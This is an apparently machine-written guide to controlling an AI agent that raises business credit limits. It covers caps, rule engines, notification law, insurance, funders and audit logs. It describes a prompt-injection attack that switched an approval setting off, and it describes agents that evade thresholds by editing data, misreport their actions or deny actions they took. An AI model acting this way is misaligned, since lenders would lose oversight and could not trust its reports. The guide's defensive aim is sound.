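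A threshold for data age stops the agent from relying on old information, such as accounts that are two years out of date. A payment feed marked "last updated this morning" may have connected without receiving any records, so a lender should check when it last received a payment record and whether the number of records looks normal.

Model confidence is harder to use. Suppose a model estimates a customer's default probability at 3 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 9 per cent. The top of that range is above the invented lender's break-even point of about 6.7 per cent, so the lender could send the case to a person. An agent's own statement that it is "95 per cent confident" is much weaker evidence, since an agent that has misread a set of accounts may still report high confidence. Neither measure helps if the data are wrong, because a model can produce a narrow range from a faulty payment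 feed.

All these thresholds apply to one increase at a time, so a lender also needs a cumulative cap for each customer and a portfolio cap across all customers. In its handbook on managing loan portfolios, the OCC stresses that risk among groups of loans may matter at least as much as the risk in individual loans. For example, a hundred increases that are each reasonable can together create too much risk if all the customers depend on the same building boom.

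An automatic stop halts all increases made without human approval when something unusual happens. If about 30 customers normally pay late each week, a week with no late payments almost certainly means that the payment data feed has failed, so the software should stop raising limits until a person has investigated. It could also stop if the agent suddenly approves twice as many requests as usual, or if customers with recent increases begin to pay late. The last signal is slower, because the lender must wait for the customers' invoices to fall due.

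### Six increases of 25 per cent

Suppose the lender's only rule is that a person must approve any increase of more than 25 per cent. An agent raises a customer's $40,000 limit by exactly 25 per cent each month for six months:

$40,000 × 1.25⁶ ≈ $152,600

| Month | Increase | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $12,500 | $62,500 |
| 3 | $15,625 | $78,125 |
| 4 | $19,531 | $97,656 |
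| 5 | $24,414 | $122,070 |
| 6 | $30,518 | $152,588 |

The limit has almost quadrupled without human approval. The rule would have sent a single request for the same 281 per cent increase to a person.

A second threshold of $10,000 per increase still lets the agent add $10,000 each month and bring a customer's limit to $100,000 after six months. A three-month wait between increases keeps the limit to $62,500 over the same period, but eight increases over two years would raise it to about $238,000.

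A cumulative cap works better, but the lender has to choose the starting point for measuring increases carefully. If the agent may add 25 per cent per calendar year, it can raise a $40,000 limit to $50,000 in December and to $62,500 in January. A cap over any 12-month period prevents this, but still lets the limit reach $78,125 after three years.

The lender can avoid both problems by measuring increases from the last limit a person approved. If a credit manager approved $40,000, the agent can go no higher than $50,000, however long it waits. Growing customers will eventually need a person's review, which takes time, but no customer will reach a large limit through the agent's decisions alone.

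Affirm, a consumer lender, judges each purchase separately instead of relying on a standing limit, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Is Being Rebuilt Around Real-Time Reality* (2026). A supplier could do the same with orders, but it would still need a cap on the total, because many small approvals can add up to a large debt.

### An authority table for the invented lender

The invented lender could set out its delegated authority as follows. Each request goes to the most senior approver that any row requires.

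| Test | Agent acts alone | Credit manager signs | Finance director signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total increases since a person last approved the limit, including this one | Up to $10,000 and up to 25% of the approved limit | Up to $50,000 | More than $50,000 |
| New limit plus the limits of related companies | Up to $75,000 | Up to $150,000 | More than $150,000 |
| Top of the model's range for default probability | Up to 5% | Up to 6.7% | More than 6.7% |
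| Age of the latest accounts | Up to 12 months | More than 12 months | Not required |

The table needs no separate threshold for a single increase, because one increase cannot exceed the total in the first row. The lender also limits unsigned increases to a combined $1 million in any 30-day period. Under this limit, if the payment feed failed and nobody noticed for four months, the agent could add roughly $4 million of credit, instead of the $20 million in the earlier example.

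The three requests in this example all come from customers whose default probability is no higher than 4 per cent at the top of the range. A bakery asks to raise its limit from $40,000 to $48,000. A person approved the existing limit, the bakery has no related companies, and its accounts are five months old. The increase is $8,000, or 20 per cent, so the agent can make it without human approval.

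A credit manager approved a $40,000 limit for a printing company, and the agent raised it to $48,000 two months ago. The company now asks for another $5,000. That is only about 10 per cent of its current limit, but it would bring the agent's total increases to $13,000, or 32.5 per cent of the limit the credit manager approved, so the credit manager has to sign.

A plant-hire company wants to raise its limit from $30,000 to $36,000. Its accounts are 14 months old, which would send the request to the credit manager. But two other companies under the same ownership already have limits totalling $120,000, so the increase would bring the group's total to $156,000, and the finance director has to sign. An agent that missed the shared ownership would treat the request as an ordinary $6,000 increase.

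The exact figures are illustrative, and a real lender should set them from its own losses and review costs.

### Enforcing the limit in the ledger

An agent might not follow its instructions, so the lender should enforce this table with a rule engine between the agent and the ledger, and should not let the agent edit limits directly.

For the bakery's request, the agent would send only the customer number and the proposed limit of $48,000. The rule engine would itself look up the current limit, earlier increases, related companies and the age of the accounts, and get the default probability directly from the model. If every test passed, the engine would write the new limit to the ledger. Otherwise, it would put the request in the right person's queue.

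The rule engine must look up these facts itself because the agent may have them wrong. If it relied on the agent for the plant-hire company's ownership, it would repeat the agent's mistake.

Simultaneous requests can also get past a cap. If two copies of the agent each request an $8,000 increase for the bakery at the same moment, and the rule engine checks both requests before recording either, both pass and the total rises by $16,000. The engine should check the cap and record the increase as one operation, so that the second check includes the first increase. Requests should also state the new limit, such as "set the limit to $48,000", instead of "add $8,000", so that the agent doesn't raise the limit twice if the connection drops and it repeats the request.

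The lender also has to close off other ways an agent could create the same exposure. The agent might be able to import limits in bulk, open a second account for the same customer, or release an order that takes the customer above its limit. If it can release blocked orders, those orders should count against the same cap.

#### Keeping the agent away from its own thresholds

A threshold offers little protection if the agent can change it. AI for FIs describes an attack that the security research firm Zenity Labs tested on a worker logged in to ChatGPT. When the worker opened a link, commands hidden in it created an agent that could read the worker's email and files. The same commands changed an email setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask", so the agent no longer needed the worker's approval. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it.

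A credit agent could have the same weakness if its approval threshold is a setting in its own account, although the test did not involve lending. The agent should have a separate login with no access to the thresholds. If it uses a credit manager's login, the ledger cannot show which of them gave an approval. Two people should approve any change to the thresholds, and only a person should be able to restart the agent after an automatic stop.

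An agent that cannot change the approval thresholds can still get around them if it can edit the data used to apply them, for example by changing the date on a set of accounts, removing an ownership link or improving a risk grade. Agents often need to enter information from documents, so a lender cannot always deny them this access. The lender can instead require a person to confirm new information before the rule engine uses it to allow an increase without human approval.

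Enforcing thresholds in code also has drawbacks. It blocks some sensible increases that an experienced manager would allow, and it applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. If somebody types $100,000 instead of $10,000, the rule engine will let the agent use the larger amount. After every change to the rules, the lender should submit test requests just above and below each threshold.

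### The European Banking Authority's guidelines

The EBA coordinates bank supervision in the European Union. Its loan-origination guidelines, listed as in force on its page *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, do not require a person to approve every automated decision. In its reply to comments on the draft, the EBA (2020) confirmed that banks can use automated models for small loans if they meet certain governance requirements. It left each bank to decide how to divide decision-making powers between committees and individual staff.

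The guidelines require a bank to put in writing the powers of people and automated models to approve credit. Under the passage on credit decisions, reproduced in the Open Risk Manual, these powers should take account of credit limits, maximum exposures and concentrations in the portfolio. Where relevant, banks should also set time limits on delegated powers or limit the size of delegated approvals. For example, a bank could give an agent authority for a year at a time, which would force someone to review its results before renewing that authority.

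Bankers had objected to the draft's limits on the number of delegated approvals. Of two papers titled *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, one proposed keeping only a time limit, with an annual review, and the other argued that the number of decisions is not correlated with the risk a bank takes. The objection is reasonable, since 100 increases of $100 matter less than one of $50,000. A cumulative dollar cap avoids the problem, and the final passage refers to the size of approvals, not their number.

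Other parts of the guidelines support portfolio caps and automatic stops. The text in Open Risk Manual's *Credit Risk Appetite, Strategy and Credit Risk Limits* requires banks to set limits for their total credit risk, for portfolios that share similar risks, and for individual borrowers. These limits should take account of connected companies. Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting* reproduces a requirement to monitor models continuously and act promptly if their performance worsens or they behave unexpectedly. The guidelines do not require software to stop by itself, but a bank whose agent can make hundreds of changes overnight may have no other way to act promptly.

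According to Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, the guidelines also call for overrides, escalation procedures and quantitative limits for automated credit decisions. Banks should regularly backtest their models by comparing predictions with actual outcomes. They should also monitor how automated decisions affect the quality of the whole portfolio.

If a bank gives its head of risk management a veto over credit approvals, it should consider giving similar powers to other risk staff. A veto is of little use if the order system releases goods seconds after an increase. The bank could wait a day before applying any increase that no person has approved. This would give risk staff time to block the increase and would rarely inconvenience a customer that had not asked for more credit.

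The guidelines can apply to an increase on an older loan if the change needs its own credit approval and the borrower has to sign a new agreement or addendum. A routine annual review that changes nothing does not trigger the new requirements. Banks can reuse the information they already hold on existing borrowers if it is accurate.

These rules apply to banks, and some also apply to other consumer lenders. A supplier that gives its customers 60 days to pay doesn't have to follow them, but it can use them as a checklist. The rules do cover invoice finance by banks, which the EBA refused requests to exclude.

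### How much should people sign off?

#### No sign-off for small increases

The best argument for letting an agent make small increases alone is that reviews can cost more than they save. Suppose the lender raises a limit by $1,000 and the customer has a 3 per cent chance of default. On the lender's earlier assumptions, a default would cost $560, so even a perfect reviewer would save an average of only $16.80 per increase, which is less than a $30 review would cost.

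Deciding every personal or small-business loan by hand can cost a lender much of what it earns, according to a World Bank Group note cited by EnterpriseAM. Volume makes the problem worse. Ahmed Abaza, whose company Synapse Analytics sells lending software in Egypt, told EnterpriseAM that banks that once approved about 10,000 people a month may end up approving 10,000 a day. At one minute per approval, that would take 21 people working eight hours a day.

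The main objection to raising limits without human approval is that a single fault, such as a broken payment feed, can cause many mistaken small increases at once. A portfolio cap and an automatic stop protect against this better than approval by a reviewer who relies on the same feed. A cumulative cap limits how much one customer can gain through repeated small increases.

#### Sign-off above a threshold

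A threshold directs people's time to the increases with the most money at stake. The lender can estimate where to put it with this formula:

smallest increase worth reviewing = cost of a review ÷ (share of bad increases caught × default probability × share drawn at default × loss given default)

If a review costs $30 and the reviewer catches one in five bad increases, the approval threshold is about $8,900 for a customer with a 3 per cent probability of default. At 6 per cent, it falls to about $4,500, so riskier customers should need sign-off for smaller increases. The formula ignores sound increases that the reviewer wrongly blocks, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher. With a less skilled reviewer who catches only one bad increase in ten, the threshold at a 3 per cent default probability doubles to about $17,900.

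People and software can learn to keep requests below an approval threshold. A salesperson who knows that increases up to $10,000 need no signature may ask for $9,900 now and another $9,900 next month. The cumulative cap catches the second request, but the lender still doesn't learn whether the increases below the threshold are sound.

A lender can learn more about an agent's credit limit increases by having a person check a random sample of them afterwards. If 5 per cent of the increases break the lender's policy, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. The lender should choose the sample itself, because the agent could otherwise supply its easiest cases.

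#### Sign-off for every increase

Requiring human sign-off on every limit increase makes it clear who is responsible. Todd Wilcox, chief executive of HSBC Egypt, said at a forum reported by EnterpriseAM that a bank failure caused by an AI model's judgement would be "difficult to defend to depositors". A human reviewer may also know about a lost contract or a family dispute that does not appear in the data. Reviewing every increase makes particular sense when an agent is new, because the lender does not yet know what mistakes it makes.

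This protection disappears if the reviewer approves every request without checking it, because the lender then has a record of human decisions that no one made. Field studies give reason to worry that workload and sales pressure weaken review, but they do not measure how often reviewers of limit increases stop checking.

The lender can test its reviewers by adding a few invented requests that clearly break its policy, while making sure the ledger blocks them even if a reviewer approves them. A reviewer who approves ten in a row has probably stopped reading them, because even one who catches only half of such requests would miss all ten about once in 1,000 tests. Catching all ten is weaker evidence that a reviewer is doing the job well, because an obvious breach of policy is easier to spot than a customer who has followed every rule but is about to fail.

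If the reviewers catch the planted requests and find few problems among the agent's smallest increases, the lender has some evidence for letting the agent make those increases without human approval. The lender should then raise the threshold in small steps and wait for payment results after each one, because the first defaults may not appear for six months or more.

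## Duties to notify customers, insurers and funders

When an agent raises a credit limit without a person signing off, nobody may notice until the customer places a larger order. The customer, the supplier's credit insurer, the funders that lend against the supplier's invoices and the manager accountable for the portfolio may all need to be told. Law governs most of what a lender must tell customers, contracts govern what it must tell insurers and funders, and the lender decides what to tell the manager.

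### Customers in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes Regulation B, which carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the regulation applies to commercial as well as personal credit, and credit means any right to defer payment of a debt, with or without a finance charge. A timber merchant that gives customers 60 days to pay is therefore a creditor.

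A creditor has to explain itself only after an adverse action. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists three kinds:

- refusing credit in substantially the amount or on the terms requested, unless the customer accepts or uses a counteroffer
- closing an account or changing its terms unfavourably, unless the change affects all or substantially all of a class of accounts
- refusing an increase to a customer that applied for one.

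A granted increase is not an adverse action under Regulation B. If the customer asked for it, the lender must still communicate the result, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lets the lender do so by implication, for example by supplying the money or goods. If the customer did not ask, there is no application to answer, so a merchant's agent could raise a joinery firm's limit from $100,000 to $150,000 overnight and Regulation B would not require the merchant to tell the firm. In 1976 Congress gave applicants a right to the reasons for adverse action, which the Senate drafters called one of their most important amendments (CFPB, 2022). That right helps customers challenge refusals, but it does not help those with more credit than they can safely use.

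If a joinery firm asks for a $150,000 credit limit and the agent offers $120,000, the agent has made a counteroffer. The merchant must send a notice of adverse action only if the firm neither accepts nor uses the $120,000.

Cutting a customer's credit limit usually counts as an unfavourable change of terms, so an agent that picks out 40 customers and lowers their limits creates 40 adverse actions. The regulation exempts action taken because the account itself is inactive, delinquent or in default. According to the CFPB's comments, the exemption generally does not cover cuts made because of an overdue bill that the customer has since paid. Blocking an order because it exceeds the limit is not an adverse action unless the customer has applied for an increase through a process the lender accepts.

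When deciding what counts as an application, the CFPB looks at what a lender does as well as its stated procedures. If the policy requires a written form but staff also decide on spoken requests, both count as applications. An enquiry also becomes an application if the lender evaluates the person, decides to decline and tells them so. The CFPB's examples involve consumers, but the same reasoning suggests that an agent could create a duty to notify a business customer by answering a casual question with "we can't raise your limit because you paid late in March".

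#### Revenue and trade credit

The form of the notice depends on the customer's revenue in its last financial year and whether the credit is trade credit. The table combines the CFPB's comments with passages of the regulation quoted in two BankersOnline discussions, one of which is *Denying large commercial applicant*.

| | Revenue of $1 million or less | Revenue above $1 million, or any trade credit |
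|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an application | 30 days after the lender has the information it needs | A reasonable time, and 30 days always counts as reasonable |
| Form | Spoken or written | Spoken or written |
| Reasons | The lender gives them, or tells the customer of its right to them, which it can do at the time of application | The lender gives them in writing if the customer asks in writing within 60 days |

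Trade credit falls under the lighter rules however small the customer is, but the CFPB generally limits the term to credit from a seller that finances its own sales. A café that buys an oven on the seller's own payment plan therefore gets less protection than one whose plan comes from a finance company. A factor that buys invoices outright falls outside the rules, but any credit it extends as part of the arrangement falls under the lighter ones.

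A lender may rely on what the customer says about its revenue. It may also give every business the fuller notice, an option that America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants* discusses for cases where revenue is hard to determine. This seems sensible for an agent, because applying a single 30-day rule reduces the chance of error. A lender that fails to send a required notice may have to pay the customer's actual losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual lawsuit.

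#### Giving the real reasons

The stated reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. If a scoring model rejects the request, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the request passes the model but a credit manager refuses it, the reasons must come from the manager's assessment. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

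An agent built on a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with the actual decision. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents sometimes denied actions they had just taken. The lender should therefore take the reasons for a decision from the records of the model, the rule engine or the manager, and use the agent only to put them into plain words.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

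The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 change postponed deadlines for collecting data on small-business lending, and a 2026 rule narrowed that data collection with effect from 30 June, according to KPMG (2026). Another rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists its three main changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, but none of the three changes concerns notices.

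Lenders still may not treat customers differently because of the race, sex or other protected characteristics of a company's officers, even unintentionally. This ban covers how lenders manage existing accounts, so it applies when an agent chooses whose limits to raise, even though the customers it passes over may never find out.

### Rules that require a request or consent

US lenders can raise a business customer's limit without asking, but some countries restrict this.

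| Country | Rule | Business borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| India | The borrower must explicitly request an increase in digital lending, and the lender must evaluate and record the request | The text does not exclude them |
| Australia | Card issuers may not invite consumers to take a higher limit | Not covered |
| Canada | Federally regulated issuers need a consumer's express consent to raise a card limit | Not covered |

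India's rule is the most relevant to business credit. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) forbids any "automatic increase in credit limit" by non-bank lenders unless the borrower has asked for it. Similar rules apply to commercial and co-operative banks, according to Mondaq. The Reserve Bank's directions define digital lending as a remote and largely automated process, do not limit it to consumers, and elsewhere recognise loans for business purposes. However, the paragraph before the rule requires lenders to collect the borrower's age, occupation and income, which makes sense for a sole trader but not for a company. A lender would be safer assuming that the rule covers both sole traders and companies. The rule would not cover a supplier that merely lets its customers pay later, because such a supplier is not a non-bank lender.

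Mondaq's *RBI Digital Lending Directions 2025* explains that until 2025, Indian lenders needed only the borrower's explicit consent to raise a credit limit. Now the customer must request each increase. The change matters because a customer can consent by tapping "yes" on an offer it never sought, or by agreeing once to all future increases, as customers of the Turkish bank in Aydin's study did. The lender also remains fully responsible if it hires another company to run part of the process.

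The Indian rule requires a customer request and an evaluation but not human approval, so an agent can still decide. It would have prevented the six monthly increases of 25 per cent described earlier unless the customer had asked for each one. It would also reduce the damage from a broken payment feed. If only 100 of the hypothetical lender's 500 customers asked for more credit, the agent could wrongly raise 100 limits instead of 500. Those 100 might be riskier than average, though, because businesses running out of cash have a strong reason to ask.

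Australia used to let issuers invite consumers to raise their credit limits if they had agreed to receive such invitations, but banned the invitations altogether from July 2018. Canada lets issuers propose an increase, but the cardholder must agree to it. Both countries' rules cover personal borrowing, so an issuer of company cards can treat them as good practice but has no duty to follow them.

### Sole traders in Europe and Colorado

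A sole trader is both a business and an individual, so personal data laws can apply where business credit rules do not. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them.

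The GDPR's example of a significant decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A refused increase or a sudden cut could clearly hurt a sole trader in the same way. A granted increase is less clearly significant because the trader can ignore it, although a trader who ended up over-indebted might argue otherwise. Adding a reviewer who approves everything is unlikely to take the decision outside Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

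Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect companies. A sole trader who runs a joinery has its protection, but loses it for decisions about the joinery's credit if they turn the business into a company. The EU AI Act's rules on credit scoring also focus on individuals.

#### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when the output of technology that processes personal data materially influences a decision about a consumer in lending or certain other areas. It does not cover an agent that raises a corporation's limit using only the corporation's records.

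It is less clear whether sole traders count as consumers. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), "consumer" covers Colorado residents acting in an individual or household context, and any individual whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a business. The second part seems broad enough to include a self-employed plumber who wants more credit. The bill also uses only part of the definition in Colorado's privacy law, leaving out the exclusion for people acting commercially. Reading the definition to include sole traders is reasonable, but no court appears to have tested it.

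Under that reading, a lender has to give the plumber two kinds of notice. Before using the software, it must clearly disclose that use, though a prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough. This duty, which has no equivalent in Regulation B, would apply even if the agent grants the increase.

If the agent refuses or cuts credit, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it, and to explain how the plumber can get more information and use their rights. Those rights include a human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must look at the available evidence and not "default to the system output".

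A Regulation B notice can satisfy both laws if it also includes what Colorado requires. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have gone further than Regulation B by requiring lenders to reveal any score behind an adverse outcome. Under the draft, "internal standards or policies" would not have counted as a reason.

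Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The AI company xAI has challenged the law, and a court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The compliance date is still 1 January, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Only the attorney general can bring cases under the new law, and if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general usually has to give the lender 60 days to fix it first.

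### Insurers

Telling the insurer late can be much more expensive than telling the customer late, because the supplier may have no cover for goods it has already shipped.

A trade credit policy usually has two ways to set the amount insured for a customer. For larger customers, the supplier applies to the insurer, which checks the customer and sets a limit. For smaller ones, many policies let the supplier set the amount itself, up to a stated ceiling called a *discretionary limit*. To do this, the supplier has to follow a procedure, such as obtaining a recent credit report or confirming that the customer has paid similar sums on time.

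An agent can use a discretionary limit without asking anyone, but the insurer may not check the evidence for it until there is a claim. If the policy requires a credit report less than 12 months old and the agent used one from 14 months ago, the supplier may discover after the default that it had no cover. A discretionary limit normally applies only to customers without a named limit, so the agent should not add the two together.

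#### A €30,000 gap

Suppose the insurer has agreed to an insured limit of €50,000 for a customer and pays 90 per cent of covered losses. The customer places an order that would take its debt to €80,000, and the agent raises the supplier's own limit to match. If the customer fails owing the full amount and nobody recovers anything, the result depends on what the supplier told the insurer:

| | Debt | Insurer pays | Supplier loses |
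|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stays at €50,000 | €50,000 | €45,000 | €5,000 |
| Agent allows €80,000, insured limit stays at €50,000 | €80,000 | €45,000 | €35,000 |
| Agent allows €80,000 after the insurer agrees to €80,000 | €80,000 | €72,000 | €8,000 |

If the supplier doesn't ask the insurer to cover the higher limit, it loses €27,000 of cover if the insurer would have agreed. If the insurer would have refused, the supplier misses a warning from a company that may know about the customer's late payments to others. An agent that assumes the cover rises with the limit will also count only €3,000 of the added €30,000 as the supplier's potential loss, when the supplier could lose all of it.

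Money recovered from the customer can reduce the supplier's loss, but the amount depends on how the policy allocates it. If a liquidator pays €16,000 on the €80,000 debt and the policy divides it in proportion to the insured and uninsured parts, €10,000 goes towards the insured €50,000. The insurer then pays 90 per cent of the remaining €40,000, or €36,000, and the supplier loses €28,000. If the policy let the supplier apply the whole €16,000 to the uninsured part first, it would lose only €19,000.

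Allianz Trade's *Manage Credit Limit*, a page for customers that want to connect their own software to the insurer, gives the example of a buyer with a €50,000 limit that orders €80,000 of goods. The supplier's system requests another €30,000 of cover and lets the supplier ship only after receiving approval. The insurer says it gives decisions at once or as soon as they are ready, so the supplier's software has to be able to hold an order while it waits. The rule engine should check for approval itself, since an agent under pressure to release orders might treat a pending request as an approved one.

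Failing to notify the insurer can also endanger existing cover. Policies commonly require the supplier to report seriously overdue invoices and stop deliveries to the customer. If an agent raises the limit of a customer with an overdue invoice, or fails to report the invoice, the insurer could have grounds to reject the whole claim. In the example, the supplier would then lose the full €80,000. The insurer can also reduce a limit for future deliveries at short notice, so its messages need to reach the ledger as well as the finance department's inbox.

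### Funders

In an invoice finance facility, the funder typically advances a percentage of the invoices it considers eligible. It may exclude invoices that are long overdue or in dispute, or that exceed the insured limit. It often caps any single customer at a set share of the total, known as a concentration limit.

Suppose the supplier has €500,000 of eligible invoices, including €50,000 from the customer above. The funder advances 85 per cent and sets a concentration limit of 10 per cent, which no other customer is close to, so the supplier can borrow €425,000. After the agent raises the customer's credit limit, the customer owes €80,000 and the invoices total €530,000, but the funder counts only €53,000 from that customer. The eligible total is therefore €503,000, and the supplier can borrow €427,550.

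The supplier has shipped another €30,000 of goods but can borrow only €2,550 more, so it has to fund the other €27,450 itself. If the funder also excludes any amount above the insured limit, it will lend nothing against the increase.

If the customer starts paying late, the supplier may be able to borrow even less, because some funders exclude all of a customer's invoices once a certain share is seriously overdue. The eligible total would then fall to €450,000 and the borrowing limit to €382,500. If the supplier had borrowed the maximum, it would have to repay €45,050 at a time when its customer had stopped paying.

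Suppliers usually report eligible invoices weekly or monthly, so they do not need to notify the funder of each increase. But a report that counts ineligible invoices overstates how much the supplier may borrow, and the contract may let the funder demand early repayment if this happens. Many facilities also require the funder's consent before the supplier makes a significant change to its credit policy. Letting an agent approve increases that a credit manager used to sign could be such a change, so the supplier should read the contract before using the agent.

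In the US, a funder can also be responsible for notifying the customer. Under the CFPB's comments, a potential buyer of a debt counts as a creditor if it influences the credit decision by indicating whether it will buy. If a finance company uses software to tell a seller that it will not fund a higher limit, the finance company and the seller may both have to ensure that the customer gets any notice it is owed. One notice can serve for all the creditors if it names each one.

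### The manager accountable for the portfolio

No outside rule described here requires a lender to tell its own credit manager about each increase, but the manager is the person most able to stop a run of bad ones. The hypothetical lender's authority table limits increases made without human sign-off to $1 million in any 30 days, which allows 125 increases at an average of $8,000 each. If each one triggered a separate alert, the manager might miss the one that matters.

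A daily summary works better than immediate alerts for ordinary increases. It could give the number and total value of increases, the largest ones, and how much of the portfolio cap remains. An immediate alert should go out if the agent uses a quarter of the monthly cap in one day, tries to exceed its authority, or raises a limit above the insured amount, or if an automatic stop occurs.

The rule engine or ledger should send these messages, because an agent that is wrong about what it has done will repeat the error in its report to the manager. The summary should arrive even on days with no increases, so that the manager can tell a quiet day from a broken reporting system.

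The lender also has to decide what happens if the manager does not reply. Treating silence as approval lets the agent keep raising limits while the manager is on holiday or ill. It is safer to suspend unsigned increases if neither the manager nor a deputy acknowledges an urgent alert within one working day. This will sometimes delay good customers unnecessarily, so the lender should do it only for serious alerts.

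### Before or after the change?

A supplier should tell its insurer about a credit limit increase before it ships the goods, because an insurer is unlikely to backdate cover for a customer that has already failed. Regular reports are enough for most funders unless the increase would break a concentration limit. Deciding when to tell the customer and the manager is harder.

Suppose the hypothetical lender holds a batch of 500 unrequested increases for two days so that the manager can look at the totals. Each sound customer brings in $400 a year from the increase, or about $2.19 in two days, so the delay costs about $1,060 across the 485 or so sound customers. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the payment feed is faulty and the batch would lose $160,000, a manager who always spots the fault saves the lender $8,000 on average. The delay therefore pays for itself if the manager would spot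 a faulty batch at least about 13 per cent of the time. That rate is easy to reach if the summary includes the number of late payments the feed recorded, but hard if it includes only the new limits.

A short hold before the increases take effect lets the manager stop them without changing customers' terms. If the manager learns of the increases just afterwards, there may still be time to reverse them before honest customers use the new credit, since consumers in Aydin's trial took time to use theirs. But a reversal would be an unfavourable change of terms, so the lender could have to send 500 adverse action notices, even though it never had to announce the increases. The exception is if the affected accounts made up substantially all of a class of accounts.

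Delaying an increase can lose a sale when a customer has asked for more credit and has an order waiting. If the customer takes a $10,000 order elsewhere and the supplier would have made 20 per cent on it, the delay costs the supplier $2,000, far more than two days of interest. Small increases requested by customers can take effect at once, with a report to the manager the same day. This exposes the supplier to bust-out fraud, because a fraudster will ask for the credit and use it immediately. The supplier could keep the delay for new accounts and for customers whose ownership or contact details have recently changed.

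A finance director who is told of a higher credit limit before it takes effect may discover that someone has taken over the company's account, or may not want staff to have more to spend. The lender should send the notice to the contact details it held before any recent change, because newer ones may belong to whoever took over the account. Silence from the customer is poor evidence that the increase is safe, since a fraudulent owner will not object, and neither will a struggling owner who needs the money.

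## Audit logs and supervisors' expectations

An auditor, a court or an insurer may ask whether an agent had the authority to change a credit limit. If they ask a year later, after the credit manager has left and the lender has replaced the agent's model, the audit log may be the only evidence. The notice sent to the customer or manager shows that the limit changed, but not whether the agent was allowed to change it.

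### What a log must contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct a credit limit increase from the log alone. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a legal note for banks, recommends keeping the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes behind any important action. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as one that looks up a balance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, also recommends keeping the agent's instructions and permissions and the version of each component. FINOS, a foundation that develops shared software and standards for financial firms, asks for a record of every action, which would include lookups as well as limit changes.

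This is a complete record for the bakery whose limit the hypothetical lender's agent raised from $40,000 to $48,000:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 18,442, 30 October 2026, 10:14:07 UTC |
| Customer | No. 1147, bakery, no related companies |
| Trigger | Customer's emailed request of 29 October |
| Limit | Old $40,000, new $48,000 |
| Balance | $37,500 |
| Last limit approved by a person | $40,000, by R. Osei, credit manager, on 14 January 2026 |
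| Accounts | Year to 31 May 2026, saved copy D-7731 |
| Payment feed | Last payment received 29 October, 16:52; 27 late payments in seven days, usually about 30 |
| Default model | Version 4.2: estimate 2.1%, range 1.1% to 3.8% |
| Agent | Language model L3, version of 2 September 2026; instructions version 9, saved copy P-9 |
| Tool calls | 10:13:40 read request; 10:13:44 read accounts; 10:14:05 asked to set limit to $48,000 |
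| Authority | Policy version 12, "agent acts alone": total increase $8,000 or 20%; group limits $48,000; top of default range 3.8%; accounts 5 months old; all tests passed |
| Portfolio cap | $612,000 of $1 million used in 30 days, including this increase |
| Approver | None required |
| Notices | Email to customer queued, address unchanged since 2022; manager's summary due at 17:00; no insurer or funder |
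| Agent's explanation | "Pays on time and needs stock for December orders" (unverified) |
| Reversal | Credit manager may set limit to $40,000, or to the balance if higher, and must send an adverse action notice |
| Codes | Previous record 9c41…e07a; this record 53fb…1d88 |

An auditor can use this record to repeat the authority tests by hand. The last limit that a person approved matters most for customers with several increases, such as the printing company.

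The lender needs saved copies of the accounts and instructions because links to the live versions will later show something different. In the approver field, "None required" is better than a blank, which could mean that somebody forgot to record the approver.

### Who can write to the log

The rule engine should write the record using facts it looks up itself, and the agent should be able to add only its explanation. The engine should save the record and change the limit in a single operation, so that if the log is offline, the bakery's limit stays at $40,000 until the log is working again.

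Someone could still alter the log afterwards to hide a mistake. A *hash chain* makes this visible by giving each record a code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code:

code of this record = hash(contents of this record, code of previous record)

In a simplified version, the system calculates each new code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new credit limit in thousands of dollars, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. For the first entry, the previous code is zero.

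| Record | New limit | Original code | Code if someone changes the first limit to $43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48,000 | 48 | 43 |
| 2 | $36,000 | 81 | 46 |
| 3 | $53,000 | 38 | 84 |

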